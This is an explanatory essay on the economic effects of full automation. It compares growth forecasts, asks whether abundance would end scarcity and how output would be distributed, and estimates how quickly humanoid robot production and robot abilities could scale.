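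The fast version implies that machines can do practically everything before 2060, decades earlier than AI researchers' median forecast of 2098 for full automation of labour. So Jones and Tonetti are less sceptical about automation than their reputation suggests, though some readers still find them too cautious. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor, who had heard Jones speak, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because he expects automation to come earlier. Jones and Tonetti describe their two versions as extremes, but the computer industry's record, which they measure from 1987 to 2017, doesn't set an upper limit for AI, because a system that could learn most jobs at once would automate faster than any industry has.

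Weak links can delay rapid growth without preventing it. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the great majority of them must be automated before growth accelerates. Suppose σ is 0.5, labour moves freely, and machines take over one task in 100 every year. Output grows by about 2% a year in the first decade, 15% a year between years 80 and 90, and 32% a year over the next five years. Several decades of ordinary growth would therefore be weak evidence that explosive growth isn't coming. If the last few tasks are never automated, however, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

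### What the other models assume

Published forecasts range from almost no effect to explosive growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) and *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) review many of them.

| Model | Assumption about AI | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | It does a few present-day tasks more cheaply | About 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year |
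| Jones and Tonetti | It automates tasks at the pace of past machines | Growth of 2.5% by 2075, or near 10% by 2040 |
| Korinek and Suh | It learns every task within a limited period | Growth of about 18% a year; wages rise, then collapse |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | It can replace labour in nearly all tasks at a realistic cost | About even odds of explosive growth by 2100 |
| GATE, from Epoch AI | More computing power automates more tasks | Near-complete automation of research within several years, then rapid growth |

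Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist, estimates a small productivity gain because he multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the saving on that work, and both are small. For example, a saving of 14% on 5% of the economy's work raises productivity by 0.7%, or 0.07 percentage points a year for a decade. He considers most tasks that AI could affect either low in value or not yet reliably automatable. The result is sensitive to such judgments. According to Jones and Tonetti, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and calculated 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times as much. Binder objects that Acemoglu in effect assumes that AI will keep its 2023 abilities for ten years. The estimate is therefore informative about the AI of 2023, but not about what would happen if AI learned to do most jobs.

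Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume that machines learn to do every task. Wages rise at first because workers crowd into the remaining tasks, where machines make them more productive, but this lasts only while there are enough machines. If machines can do 90% of tasks but there is less than nine times as much machine labour as human labour, it becomes profitable to put some people back on tasks that machines can do. At 99%, the threshold is 99 times. When automation outpaces the supply of machines in this way, people compete directly with them and wages fall. Trammell and Korinek warn that the final level of wages depends on how the transition unfolds and can't be determined from past data.

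Trammell and Korinek also explain that machines that build more machines are enough to make growth fast, but growth keeps accelerating only if the machines also get better at building them. Scarce land and minerals slow growth less than one might expect. In a simple model with a fixed population, technological progress of 1% a year produces growth of 1.5% when machines earn a third of all income, but 20% when machines earn 95% and natural resources earn the rest.

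Automating research but not production has a less certain effect, because ideas get harder to find. By one estimate, keeping technology growing at the same rate after it has doubled takes eight times as much research. If production still needed people, doubled technology would provide only about twice as many resources for research, so progress would slow. Chip research looks more favourable, because keeping up the pace after a doubling has taken only about 15% more researchers, though advances in other industries may have helped. Trammell and Korinek think AI software also meets the condition for accelerating progress, at least if one ignores other inputs, such as data from real work.

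Erdil and Besiroglu's argument depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. In their simplest model, which assumes no technological progress, if an AI system that replaces one worker costs $15,000, growth exceeds 30% a year once the economy saves about 20% of its output. They get the $15,000 from an estimate of the human brain's processing power. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assume, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Falling hardware prices could bring the cost back to $15,000 in about eight years, but the calculation leaves out robots. They also consider nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and shortages of land or energy. They judge each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it, but give explosive growth only even odds overall.

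In GATE, investment in computing automates tasks, the extra output pays for more computing, and the cycle repeats. Trammell and Korinek call parts of such models speculative. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes another recent model, by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Two explanations for the disagreement are common. O'Neill and colleagues write that AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. This fits Acemoglu, whose model contains nothing like AGI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to economists taking bottlenecks more seriously. This fits Jones and Tonetti better, since they let machines eventually take over nearly every task and attribute the slow acceleration of growth to weak links.

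### Whether adoption takes years or decades

Most of these models assume that a firm switches to a machine as soon as the machine is cheaper than a worker. Real firms take longer, and the delay can determine whether growth is explosive. A 20-fold rise in output averages at least 30% a year only if it happens within 11 years. Over 40 years, it averages about 8% a year.

The case for a long delay rests on earlier technologies that spread through the whole economy, such as electricity. Karger and colleagues, citing the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, write that even the most powerful technologies can take decades to change total output. Firms have to replace equipment, retrain staff and reorganize their work before they get the full benefit.

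Binder thinks AGI will spread more like skilled workers entering the economy than like cars or trains. Cars needed roads and filling stations, whereas a company that hires an accountant mostly gives her a computer and a password. An AI accountant could use the same software and answer the same emails. Binder adds that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet.

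The comparison with a new hire works best for AI that can do an entire job. If it can do only 95% of the job, the company has to redesign the work so that people can do the other 5%, much as factory owners had to rearrange their buildings around electric motors. Weak links would then slow adoption as well as output. The comparison is also stronger for office work, as Binder acknowledges, because physical work requires robots, which can't be downloaded like software.

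Binder calls a few years of delay a rounding error, given that AGI might arrive in 2030 or in 2050. But he assumes that the delay will last only a few years, which is what he needs to show. A 30-year delay would matter more than the 20-year difference between those dates.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments could hold back such a profitable technology for long. During the Industrial Revolution, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints out anyway from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. The technology still took decades to spread, so the example only partly supports the expectation of fast adoption.

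More recently, China's economy sustained growth of about 10% a year, and at times reached about 15%, while it caught up with richer countries. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that explosive growth requires only twice that peak rate, and that AI could help with the construction. But China could copy factories that already existed elsewhere, while the first automated economy would have to work out how to build its own.

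## Would full automation end scarcity?

An economy that doubled every year or two would soon produce far more than people consume today. Whether that would end scarcity also depends on what people want and who receives the goods. Technology executives who promise abundance usually make predictions about both output and distribution, and either prediction could be right without the other.

### What Musk, Altman and Amodei have promised

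Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, predicted at an investment forum in November 2025 that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*). He compared having a job to growing vegetables, which some people do even though they could buy them. He also said money would stop being relevant "if you go out long enough". The article's headline applies the 10-to-20-year timeframe to both predictions, but Musk gave it only for the first.

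In *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Musk advised people in January 2026 not to save for retirement because "it won't matter" in 10 or 20 years. A longer quotation in ABP Live's *Universal High Income, Free Goods* includes the condition that saving will be irrelevant if "any of the things that we've said are true". That condition is too weak, because a retired couple would still have to pay rent even if, for example, AI outperformed every doctor.

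Musk's prediction of when money will become irrelevant grew much more specific over the summer. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’*, quotes him in June as expecting it "at some point in the future". In July he said it would happen within ten years, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. He was vaguer again at the White House on 29 September, when he called an "age of abundance" the most likely long-term outcome, according to Gulf News' *Elon Musk*. He also told an investment firm's annual conference that a superintelligent system could build anyone a castle as a "side project", but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity* does not say when this would be possible.

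Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic attach more conditions to their forecasts. In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and says that with good governance people could then in theory have anything else. In the October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei describes AI that compresses 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He is less confident that AI will reduce poverty and inequality, because economies depend on human institutions as well as technology.

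| | Output | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Musk | "Several orders of magnitude" above today's | Everyone, through a "universal high income" that the government pays |
| Altman | Abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s | Everyone, if superintelligence is cheap and no person, company or country controls too much of it |
| Amodei | Decades of medical progress within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI | Poor countries could grow by 20% a year in a "dream scenario" |

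### Keynes's forecast of 1930

The economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar forecast in his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren". He expected living standards in advanced countries to be four to eight times higher within a century if there were no major wars or large rise in population. People would then work perhaps 15 hours a week, mainly because they would find it hard to give up work altogether.

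Keynes was right about output, even though there was a world war and the world's population roughly quadrupled. Output per person is now about seven times its 1930 level in the United States and between four and five times in Britain. But he was wrong about working hours. A full-time week in the two countries was about 47 hours around 1930 and is still around 40. An American could now produce as much as a 1930 worker did in less than ten hours a week, but very few people choose to work so little.

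Keynes's own distinction between absolute and relative needs may be part of the explanation. People feel absolute needs, such as hunger, whatever their neighbours have, but feel relative needs only because satisfying those needs puts them above others. Keynes thought relative needs might be insatiable, but expected society to meet the absolute ones soon. He seems to have underestimated how many new things people would want for good reasons. In 1930 nobody could buy antibiotics or a mobile phone, and wanting these has little to do with outdoing the neighbours.

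Employers would have no reason to hire people after full automation, so his mistake doesn't show that people would keep their jobs. But it does count against Musk's claim, in NDTV Profit's *Money Won't Matter In 2036, Elon Musk Makes Bold Claim*, that machines will provide more than anyone could consume. Altman predicts that people will find new things to want and that their expectations will rise as fast as technology does. He points out that a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago would think people today already have "unimaginable luxuries".

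### How long a tenfold increase would take

Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. This seems about right. American output per person is roughly three and a half times the world average after adjusting for prices, so a tenfold increase, or about 3.3 doublings, would raise the world average to about three times the current American level.

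| Doubling time | Years until output is ten times as large |
| --- | --- |
| 1 year | 3.3 |
| 2 years | 6.6 |
| 28 years (growth of 2.5% a year) | 93 |

The first two rows leave out the slower growth at the start. In Binder's model of the transition, the first doubling takes four to five years and the second a little over two. If later doublings take one to two years each, output reaches ten times its present level after eight to ten years. Binder therefore writes that full automation could extend a wealthy American's living standard to everyone "within a decade or so".

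People also have to receive the output, but an economy growing at its maximum rate reinvests almost all of it. If people consumed half of output instead of today's four-fifths, output would have to grow 16-fold, or double four times, for consumption to rise tenfold. Binder's doubling time for an economy that reinvests half its output is 2.2 to 3 years, including construction delays, so this would take 9 to 12 years, not counting the slow start.

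On these figures, Musk could be right about output in 2036 only if capable AI were available almost immediately and robot factories started to spread at once. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, but even that AI might have an industrial base much smaller than today's economy. Musk's claim about "several orders of magnitude" would require even more growth, since three orders of magnitude is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. If energy use grew as fast as output, the waste heat after a thousandfold increase would make the Earth dangerously hot.

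Much smaller increases would be enough to end scarcity in the weak sense, which covers only basic goods such as food and shelter. Giving everyone in the world the average American standard of living would require roughly 3.5 times today's world output, less than two doublings. Rich countries could probably already provide the basics for all their residents, and those who still go without do so mainly because of how goods are distributed.

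### Penthouses, paintings and personal attention

After Musk proposed a universal high income in April 2026, an X user asked who would get the penthouse if money meant nothing. Musk replied that everyone could have one, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse"*. Robots could build everyone a large flat with marble floors, but each building has only one top floor. If every family lived in its own tower, other towers would block most of their views.

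In his 1976 book "Social Limits to Growth", the economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods, meaning goods that are in fixed supply or that lose their value as more people get them. A cottage in unspoilt countryside is less pleasant once a hundred others are built around it. A degree does less to help a graduate stand out to employers when every applicant has one. Hirsch compared the result to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

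Higher output doesn't relieve this kind of scarcity. If 1,000 families want to live on a seafront with 100 plots, 900 must live elsewhere, whether the average income is $20,000 or $2 million. Cheap goods may even intensify the competition. Suppose a household spends $40,000 a year on manufactured goods and $10,000 on the land under its home. If the goods become 90% cheaper, it can buy the same amount for $4,000 and has $36,000 left to bid for a better location. If its neighbours do the same, rents rise and the average household lives no closer to the sea. In practice, households would also buy more manufactured goods, so rents wouldn't absorb all the savings.

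Pratyush Rai, who runs an AI company, raised this problem in response to Musk's proposal, saying that everyone with a high income would compete for "the same houses, land, schools, lifestyle" (Fox Business, *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*). He is only partly right about houses and schools, since robots could build more houses and AI could teach every child well, but land would be harder to add. Altman argued in his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything" that a house would cost little more than the rent of the robots that built it, but he assumed that the buyer already owned the land. A defender of abundance could answer that much of a location's value comes from what people have built nearby, and that machines could build many more attractive towns. This would help someone who wants a lively neighbourhood with good trains, but not someone who wants to live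 next to Central Park.

Original works are scarce for a different reason. A machine might copy a Vermeer so well that no expert could tell the difference, but there would still be only about three dozen paintings by Vermeer. The copy would fully satisfy people who just want to look at the picture, but not those who want the one he touched or want others to know they own the original.

Human attention is also limited. Binder mentions round-the-clock personal care as something people might want once production is cheap. Robots could provide it to everyone, but if people insist on human carers who each work 40 hours a week, every client needs more than four of them, so most people can't be clients. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, expects spending to shift toward a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human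 provided them. He compares this to the movement of 40% of the American workforce from farms into factories and offices. Altman gives a similar reason to expect this shift. He thinks people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines.

Nobody knows how large this sector would be. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Imas, asked whether people who serve other people could ever make up a big part of an economy in which machines can physically do everything. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) argues that such work would at least keep people employed, because many jobs that employers could automate today still exist. But some of those jobs may survive because the machines are expensive or unreliable, and full automation would remove those obstacles.

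### Who would receive the output

Musk's comparison with growing vegetables assumes that people who don't grow their own have money to spend at the shop. If wages fell far enough, people would need money from property they owned, from the government or from charity. High output doesn't guarantee them that money. In the United States, one of the world's richest countries, only 55% of adults say they have enough emergency savings to cover three months of expenses, according to a Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites.

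Musk's answer is the universal high income. Sanjeev Sanyal, a former economic adviser to India's finance ministry, replied that it would bankrupt any government that attempted it. Musk has not said how high the income would be, but paying $50,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $13.5 trillion a year, more than two-fifths of what the country now produces and over twice what the federal government collects. Sanyal is therefore right about today's economy, but if output were ten times as large and prices were unchanged, the same payments would take only about 4% of output.

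This is the best argument about distribution that defenders of abundance have. A small tax would support everyone, and taxpayers would hardly notice it. Falling prices would also let each dollar buy more. The argument is much weaker during the transition, because AI could eliminate many jobs before output had doubled. At twice today's output, the payments would still take more than a fifth of what the country produced.

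Musk also says the Treasury could simply issue the cheques. When his interviewer at The Economist objected that this would cause inflation, he predicted deflation, because output would grow faster than the supply of money. If total spending doubled while output rose tenfold, average prices would indeed fall by 80%. But Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise in the first years, which may be when newly unemployed people need the cheques. Land could also become more expensive even if everything else got cheaper. And a cheque is useful only if sellers want money, so Musk can't rely on cheques to feed people in 2036 and also expect money not to matter by then.

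Several economists doubt that the machines' owners would agree to share. Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania thinks machines will eventually do all the work, though later than Musk expects because robots are still expensive. Rogelberg reports that she worries those who gain from AI will ask why they should pay for other people's problems. Samuel Solomon, a labour economist at Temple University, told Rogelberg that even if people clearly needed a basic income, finding the political will to provide it would be a separate problem. Musk told The Economist he would be fine with paying "trillions in tax", but that doesn't commit other billionaires to doing the same.

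Fortune (2026) describes a scenario that Imas takes seriously, in which capital owners already have all they want, displaced workers can't afford to buy anything, and demand collapses. Imas thinks the economy is unlikely to shrink in this way. Binder's calculations suggest another reason for doubt: an automated economy can use its output to build more machines, so it could keep growing for years while most people bought very little. Its owners would not need customers in the way a carmaker does now, which weakens some people's hope that companies will have to share because they depend on customers.

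Governments might also have less reason to care about their citizens. Binder argues that they have had to listen to citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by automated factories and defended by robots wouldn't need them for either, much like a state that lives on oil. "Full automation could make every state a petrostate," he writes. This is a risk but not inevitable, since Norway shares its oil wealth widely. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that countries should settle how to share the wealth before their governments stop depending on workers.

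Altman once favoured a basic income but told The Atlantic in April 2026 that he now prefers "collective ownership". That could be safer for citizens, because a government would probably find it harder to confiscate shares than to cut a monthly payment. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he warned that most people would end up worse off if policy didn't adapt, and proposed taxing companies and land. If cheap goods left people with more money and they spent much of it competing for good locations, the land tax would return some of it to the public. Fortune (2026) reports that others have suggested taxing capital more heavily than labour, or taxing the computing that AI uses.

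None of these plans would by itself help people in countries that own few machines. Musk says everyone in the world will get excellent medical care, but the cheques he proposes would come from the United States Treasury. A government in Malawi can't tax robot factories in Texas, so its citizens would depend on cheap imports, foreign aid or factories of their own.

The investor Vinod Khosla added a condition to Musk's prediction, though he wasn't necessarily endorsing its date. He wrote that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). Khosla is right that politics could prevent most people from benefiting, but even ideal politics would not make money irrelevant.

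### What full automation could and could not deliver

Full automation could end scarcity in the weak sense. On Binder's figures, machines could produce enough basic goods for everyone within about a decade, and a modest tax would then pay for them. Housing would be the hardest basic good to make nearly free, because every home needs land. A government could offer cheap homes where land is plentiful, but not in the most popular parts of London or Mumbai.

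Full automation could not end scarcity in the strong sense, in which price doesn't ration any good. If more people want a seafront plot than there are plots, someone has to decide who gets one. Societies can use prices, queues, lotteries or political favours, and abolishing money would remove only prices. Even a society without money, like the one in the Iain M. Banks science fiction novels that Musk often cites, would need some way to decide who lives by the sea.

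Musk's prediction that work will be optional therefore requires only weak post-scarcity and a fair way to share the output. His prediction that money won't matter requires something close to strong post-scarcity, and it could fail even if he delivers all the robots he has promised on schedule.

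## What robot production shows

In 2025, factories worldwide made about 16,000 humanoid robots, roughly one for every 225,000 people who work. Anyone who expects machines to take over physical labour soon has to explain how that number could grow fast enough. Denain and Rivière (2026) study this question for Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They look at how fast production has grown, both recently and in past emergencies, and at which factories and parts would run short.

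| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |

If the trend continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this figure. Output can easily double when it starts from a few hundred, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, so sales are weak evidence of what factory owners would pay for. Quadruped robots are a better guide because companies already use them for inspection and security.

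Newer shipment figures also include many robots not meant for production work. Nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, 432% more than a year earlier, according to market data in City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. At that rate, shipments double about every five months. But Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* cites another research firm's finding that more than 60% of robot shipments in those months were for entertainment, data collection or research.

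### Tanks, rubber and drones

A humanoid that could do most manual jobs would attract far more buyers than today's models. Denain and Rivière estimate how quickly manufacturers could respond by comparing how fast output of other products grew before and after a sudden surge in demand. A factor of 2 in this table means output doubled in a year.

| Product | Yearly factor before | Yearly factor after | After ÷ before |
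| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

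From the cases they consider most comparable, they conclude that a surge multiplies the yearly factor by 1.4 to 2.2. This range is partly a matter of judgment, because it excludes the highest case, rubber, and the lowest, drones. Rubber is a poor model for fast growth because the industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with government money.

The calculation gives much higher growth rates for slow-growing industries. Output of robotic arms grows by about 9% a year. Multiplying that growth factor of 1.09 by 1.4 gives growth of 52% a year, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives 140%. For humanoids, Denain and Rivière assume that the doubling time first lengthens to nine months, which brings output to about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. If demand surges then, three years of faster growth bring output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

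Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, thinks new hardware spreads much more slowly. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he recalls attending a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a German motorway. In August 2026 Waymo, the American leader in driverless taxis, had a licence for only about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. But engineers knew how to build a working tank before the wartime surge, whereas they spent most of the years since 1987 getting driverless cars to work. The wartime record is therefore relevant only once someone has a robot worth mass-producing.

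### Factories, workers and gears

Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months if money were not a constraint, while most Western countries would need two years or more. Converting an American car plant takes only six to ten months, so Western companies would probably start by converting car plants.

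Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. This estimate assumes that Agility Robotics' RoboFab factory, which currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year, can reach 60% of its target of 10,000. But the assumed output per square foot is close to that of car factories, and a Chinese production line shown in Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China* finishes a humanoid every 30 minutes, or about 10,000 a year.

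Denain and Rivière estimate that these factories would need about 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 staff. The staffing estimate may be too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people in 70,000 square feet. At that density, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000 people, though larger plants should need fewer people per robot. Companies could still fill 800,000 jobs, because most don't require advanced skills and workers could train during construction.

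Gears are a tighter limit. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so each major joint needs a precision reducer, a gearbox that trades speed for force. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation has six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, among others. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Either supply is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, and only if no other industry gets any. Cameras, batteries and bearings are far more plentiful.

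Reducer output should rise, since making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms or extreme precision of chip making. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. But hands with many moving fingers could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

Current contracts are much smaller. According to Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026), the British company Humanoid arranged in May to buy at least a million actuators, the parts that move a robot's joints, from the German supplier Schaeffler over five years. A million would be enough for 25,000 to 50,000 robots, at 20 to 40 actuators each.

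If demand surges at the end of 2027, manufacturers will spend much of 2028 building capacity. Allowing for this delay and the shortage of reducers, Denain and Rivière call 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year "clearly achievable" by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. These estimates are lower than the 10 to 30 million they derived from past surges because they account for limits on factories and parts.

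They also assume that ordinary people design, manage and staff everything, without direction from superintelligent AI. They mostly set aside robots that build robots, which they expect to speed up production after the first few waves. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics company Pantograph, told Hindustan Times that a robot will be able to assemble others like itself in less than two years. Automating assembly alone wouldn't raise the ceiling much, because assembly workers aren't the scarcest input. The robots would also have to help make reducers and build factories.

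### From 10 million robots to a billion

If factories made 10 million humanoid robots in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would make 640 million in the seventh. Total production would reach 630 million after six years and 1.27 billion after seven, so the billionth robot would be made in the seventh year. Even if each robot lasted only three years, 1.12 billion would still be working at the end of that year.

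The world's workforce is about 3.6 billion people, and the number of robots would pass that in the ninth year. But a robot isn't equivalent to a worker, because its hours and speed can differ. A robot that works three times as many hours as a person, at a third of the speed, does one person's work.

Denain and Rivière consider production of up to 10 million robots a year plausible for the end of 2030. If factories made 10 million in 2031 and doubled output every year, the billionth robot would arrive in 2037. Starting with 3 million would delay it by two years, and starting with 10 million but doubling output only every two years would delay it by four. The growth rate after 2030 therefore matters more than the exact number of robots made that year.

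Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thinks production could grow much faster. In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), he estimates that it could reach a billion robots a year within five years, mainly by converting car factories, which already handle a comparable amount of material. But building a billion robots of Denain and Rivière's design each year would take 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current world production. Car factories have the floor space and steel, but manufacturers would still have to make the reducers or design a robot that needs fewer of them.

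Todd has a stronger case on price. He expects the cost of a humanoid to fall by about 20% each time production doubles. At that rate, a $100,000 robot would cost under $10,000 after about ten doublings. The average price of humanoids from Unitree, a large Chinese maker, fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, although selling a larger share of small models could also lower the average.

### What robots do in paid work

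Denain and Rivière's surge begins only when robots can do most manual tasks, so its date depends on what robots can do. The same researchers had reviewed robots' abilities two months earlier in *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026). The review covered only robots that act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots because they repeat programmed movements.

| Task | Stage in February 2026 | Evidence |
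| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Commercial use | Over 99% reliable, at close to human speed |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Works in the lab | About 95% accurate, at a quarter of human speed |
| Folding basic laundry | Works in the lab | 95% success with T-shirts and shorts, 75% with harder items such as jeans |
| Inserting keys or earphones | Severe limits even in the lab | Usually 3 to 5 times slower than people, with no proof that it works on new objects |
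| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | A robot held the planks while a person drove the screws |

They think the main obstacle is transfer, which means getting robots to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Warehouse robots mostly avoid this problem because their owners can arrange the building around them, but construction robots have to work on sites that change every day.

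Results from later in 2026 show progress on narrow tasks. In March a Xiaomi humanoid that loads nuts in a car factory succeeded 90.2% of the time. By July its success rate was 98%, compared with about 99% for people, according to Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026). Its failure rate had fallen almost fivefold in four months. On two newer tasks it succeeded 90% of the time. Xiaomi reported these figures itself and hasn't explained how often people had to step in. By September, City News Service reports, a Shanghai factory was using a robotic system from Flexiv to install memory cards, so some precise insertion work has moved out of the lab.

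Robots can have a high success rate and still do little work. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen humanoids that load parts at a Chinese bearing factory with over 98% success. After a year, they had run for around 1,000 hours and handled 60,000 parts. The robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. At that speed, one person could have loaded all 60,000 in about 250 hours, or a little over six weeks of full-time work. The article estimates that humanoids are at least eight years away from doing harder jobs in car making, such as wiring, welding and painting.

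Carmakers' own trials are similarly limited. A humanoid at BMW's plant in South Carolina only loaded metal parts, 90,000 of them over 11 months. Volny.centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* notes that nobody has publicly shown that such a robot pays for itself on a production line. Renault plans to have ten humanoids at the end of 2026 and 350 a year later, but it still calls human dexterity irreplaceable. Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* reports that UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer, puts its Walker S2 at 30% to 50% of a worker's productivity and aims for 80% by 2027.

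General ability is further behind. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) describes a list of 15 robot tasks, such as opening doors and peeling an orange, most of them trivial for an eight-year-old. The start-up Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within four months, faster than the list's author expected. But its robot succeeded only 52% of the time and usually took 4 to 10 times as long as a person. Another company had to retrain its robot for every new item on the shelves of a Chinese pharmacy warehouse.

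Robots are more likely to make a mistake in longer jobs. If a job has 50 steps and a robot completes each with 98% reliability, it finishes the job without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 95% of the time. A robot that can notice and correct its own mistakes doesn't need to be as reliable at each step, but today's models rarely manage tasks that last more than a few minutes.

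Some evidence supports Cotra's view that software holds robots back more than hardware does. Tesla's humanoid robots served drinks at a 2024 event, but people apparently controlled them remotely, so the hardware could do work that the software couldn't. A company that solved the software problem could update every robot it had sold.

### Hands and the sense of touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks says he thinks many companies are training their robots on the wrong data. He criticizes Tesla and Figure, another maker of humanoids, for relying on videos of people at work. A video shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or whether an object is starting to slip. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. In one experiment, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds, but took about four times as long after researchers numbed her fingertips.

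Other kinds of AI have learned from huge amounts of data, but Brooks argues that they had a head start. Engineers already knew how to record speech, images and text in forms that kept what people need to understand them. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch. He therefore expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. (His own company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for some of the same work.)

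Ordinary video doesn't record the forces a robot has to apply. A reader of Brooks's post replied that language models learned to write without seeing or feeling the things they write about, but the text they learned from contains what they have to produce. Recording the forces is a better answer to Brooks. Genesis AI, a robotics company, has built a glove that captures pressure as well as movement, and says its robotic hands can make an omelette in 20 steps (Fox News' *New AI brain lets robots move like humans*). Brooks objects only to relying on ordinary video, which companies can stop doing, though no one knows how much of the human sense of touch a robot needs.

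Durability is a separate problem for robot hands. Brooks writes that no one has made jointed fingers strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial use, which is why most robots still have simple grippers. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he expects dexterous hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030 and hopes they will by 2040. Factories could build millions of useful robots before then, since moving boxes doesn't require fingers. Full automation would also require machines to do wiring, repairs and other work that needs fingers.

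### People in nearly unmanned factories

Some factories already run with almost nobody inside. FANUC, a Japanese company, has a plant where robots build other robots, reportedly for up to 30 days without supervision. People still have to restock and maintain the plant, and they designed its products and processes to suit machines. It is good evidence that machines can make a standard product in a building designed for them, but not that they could take over an ordinary workshop.

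Newer robots also need people's help. Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm that stows and picks goods in an area without people, signals for human help when it can't handle an item. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads boxes, needs an employee to bring it to the right container. At the time of Jacobs's article, someone had to change the Walker S2's hands when it switched tasks.

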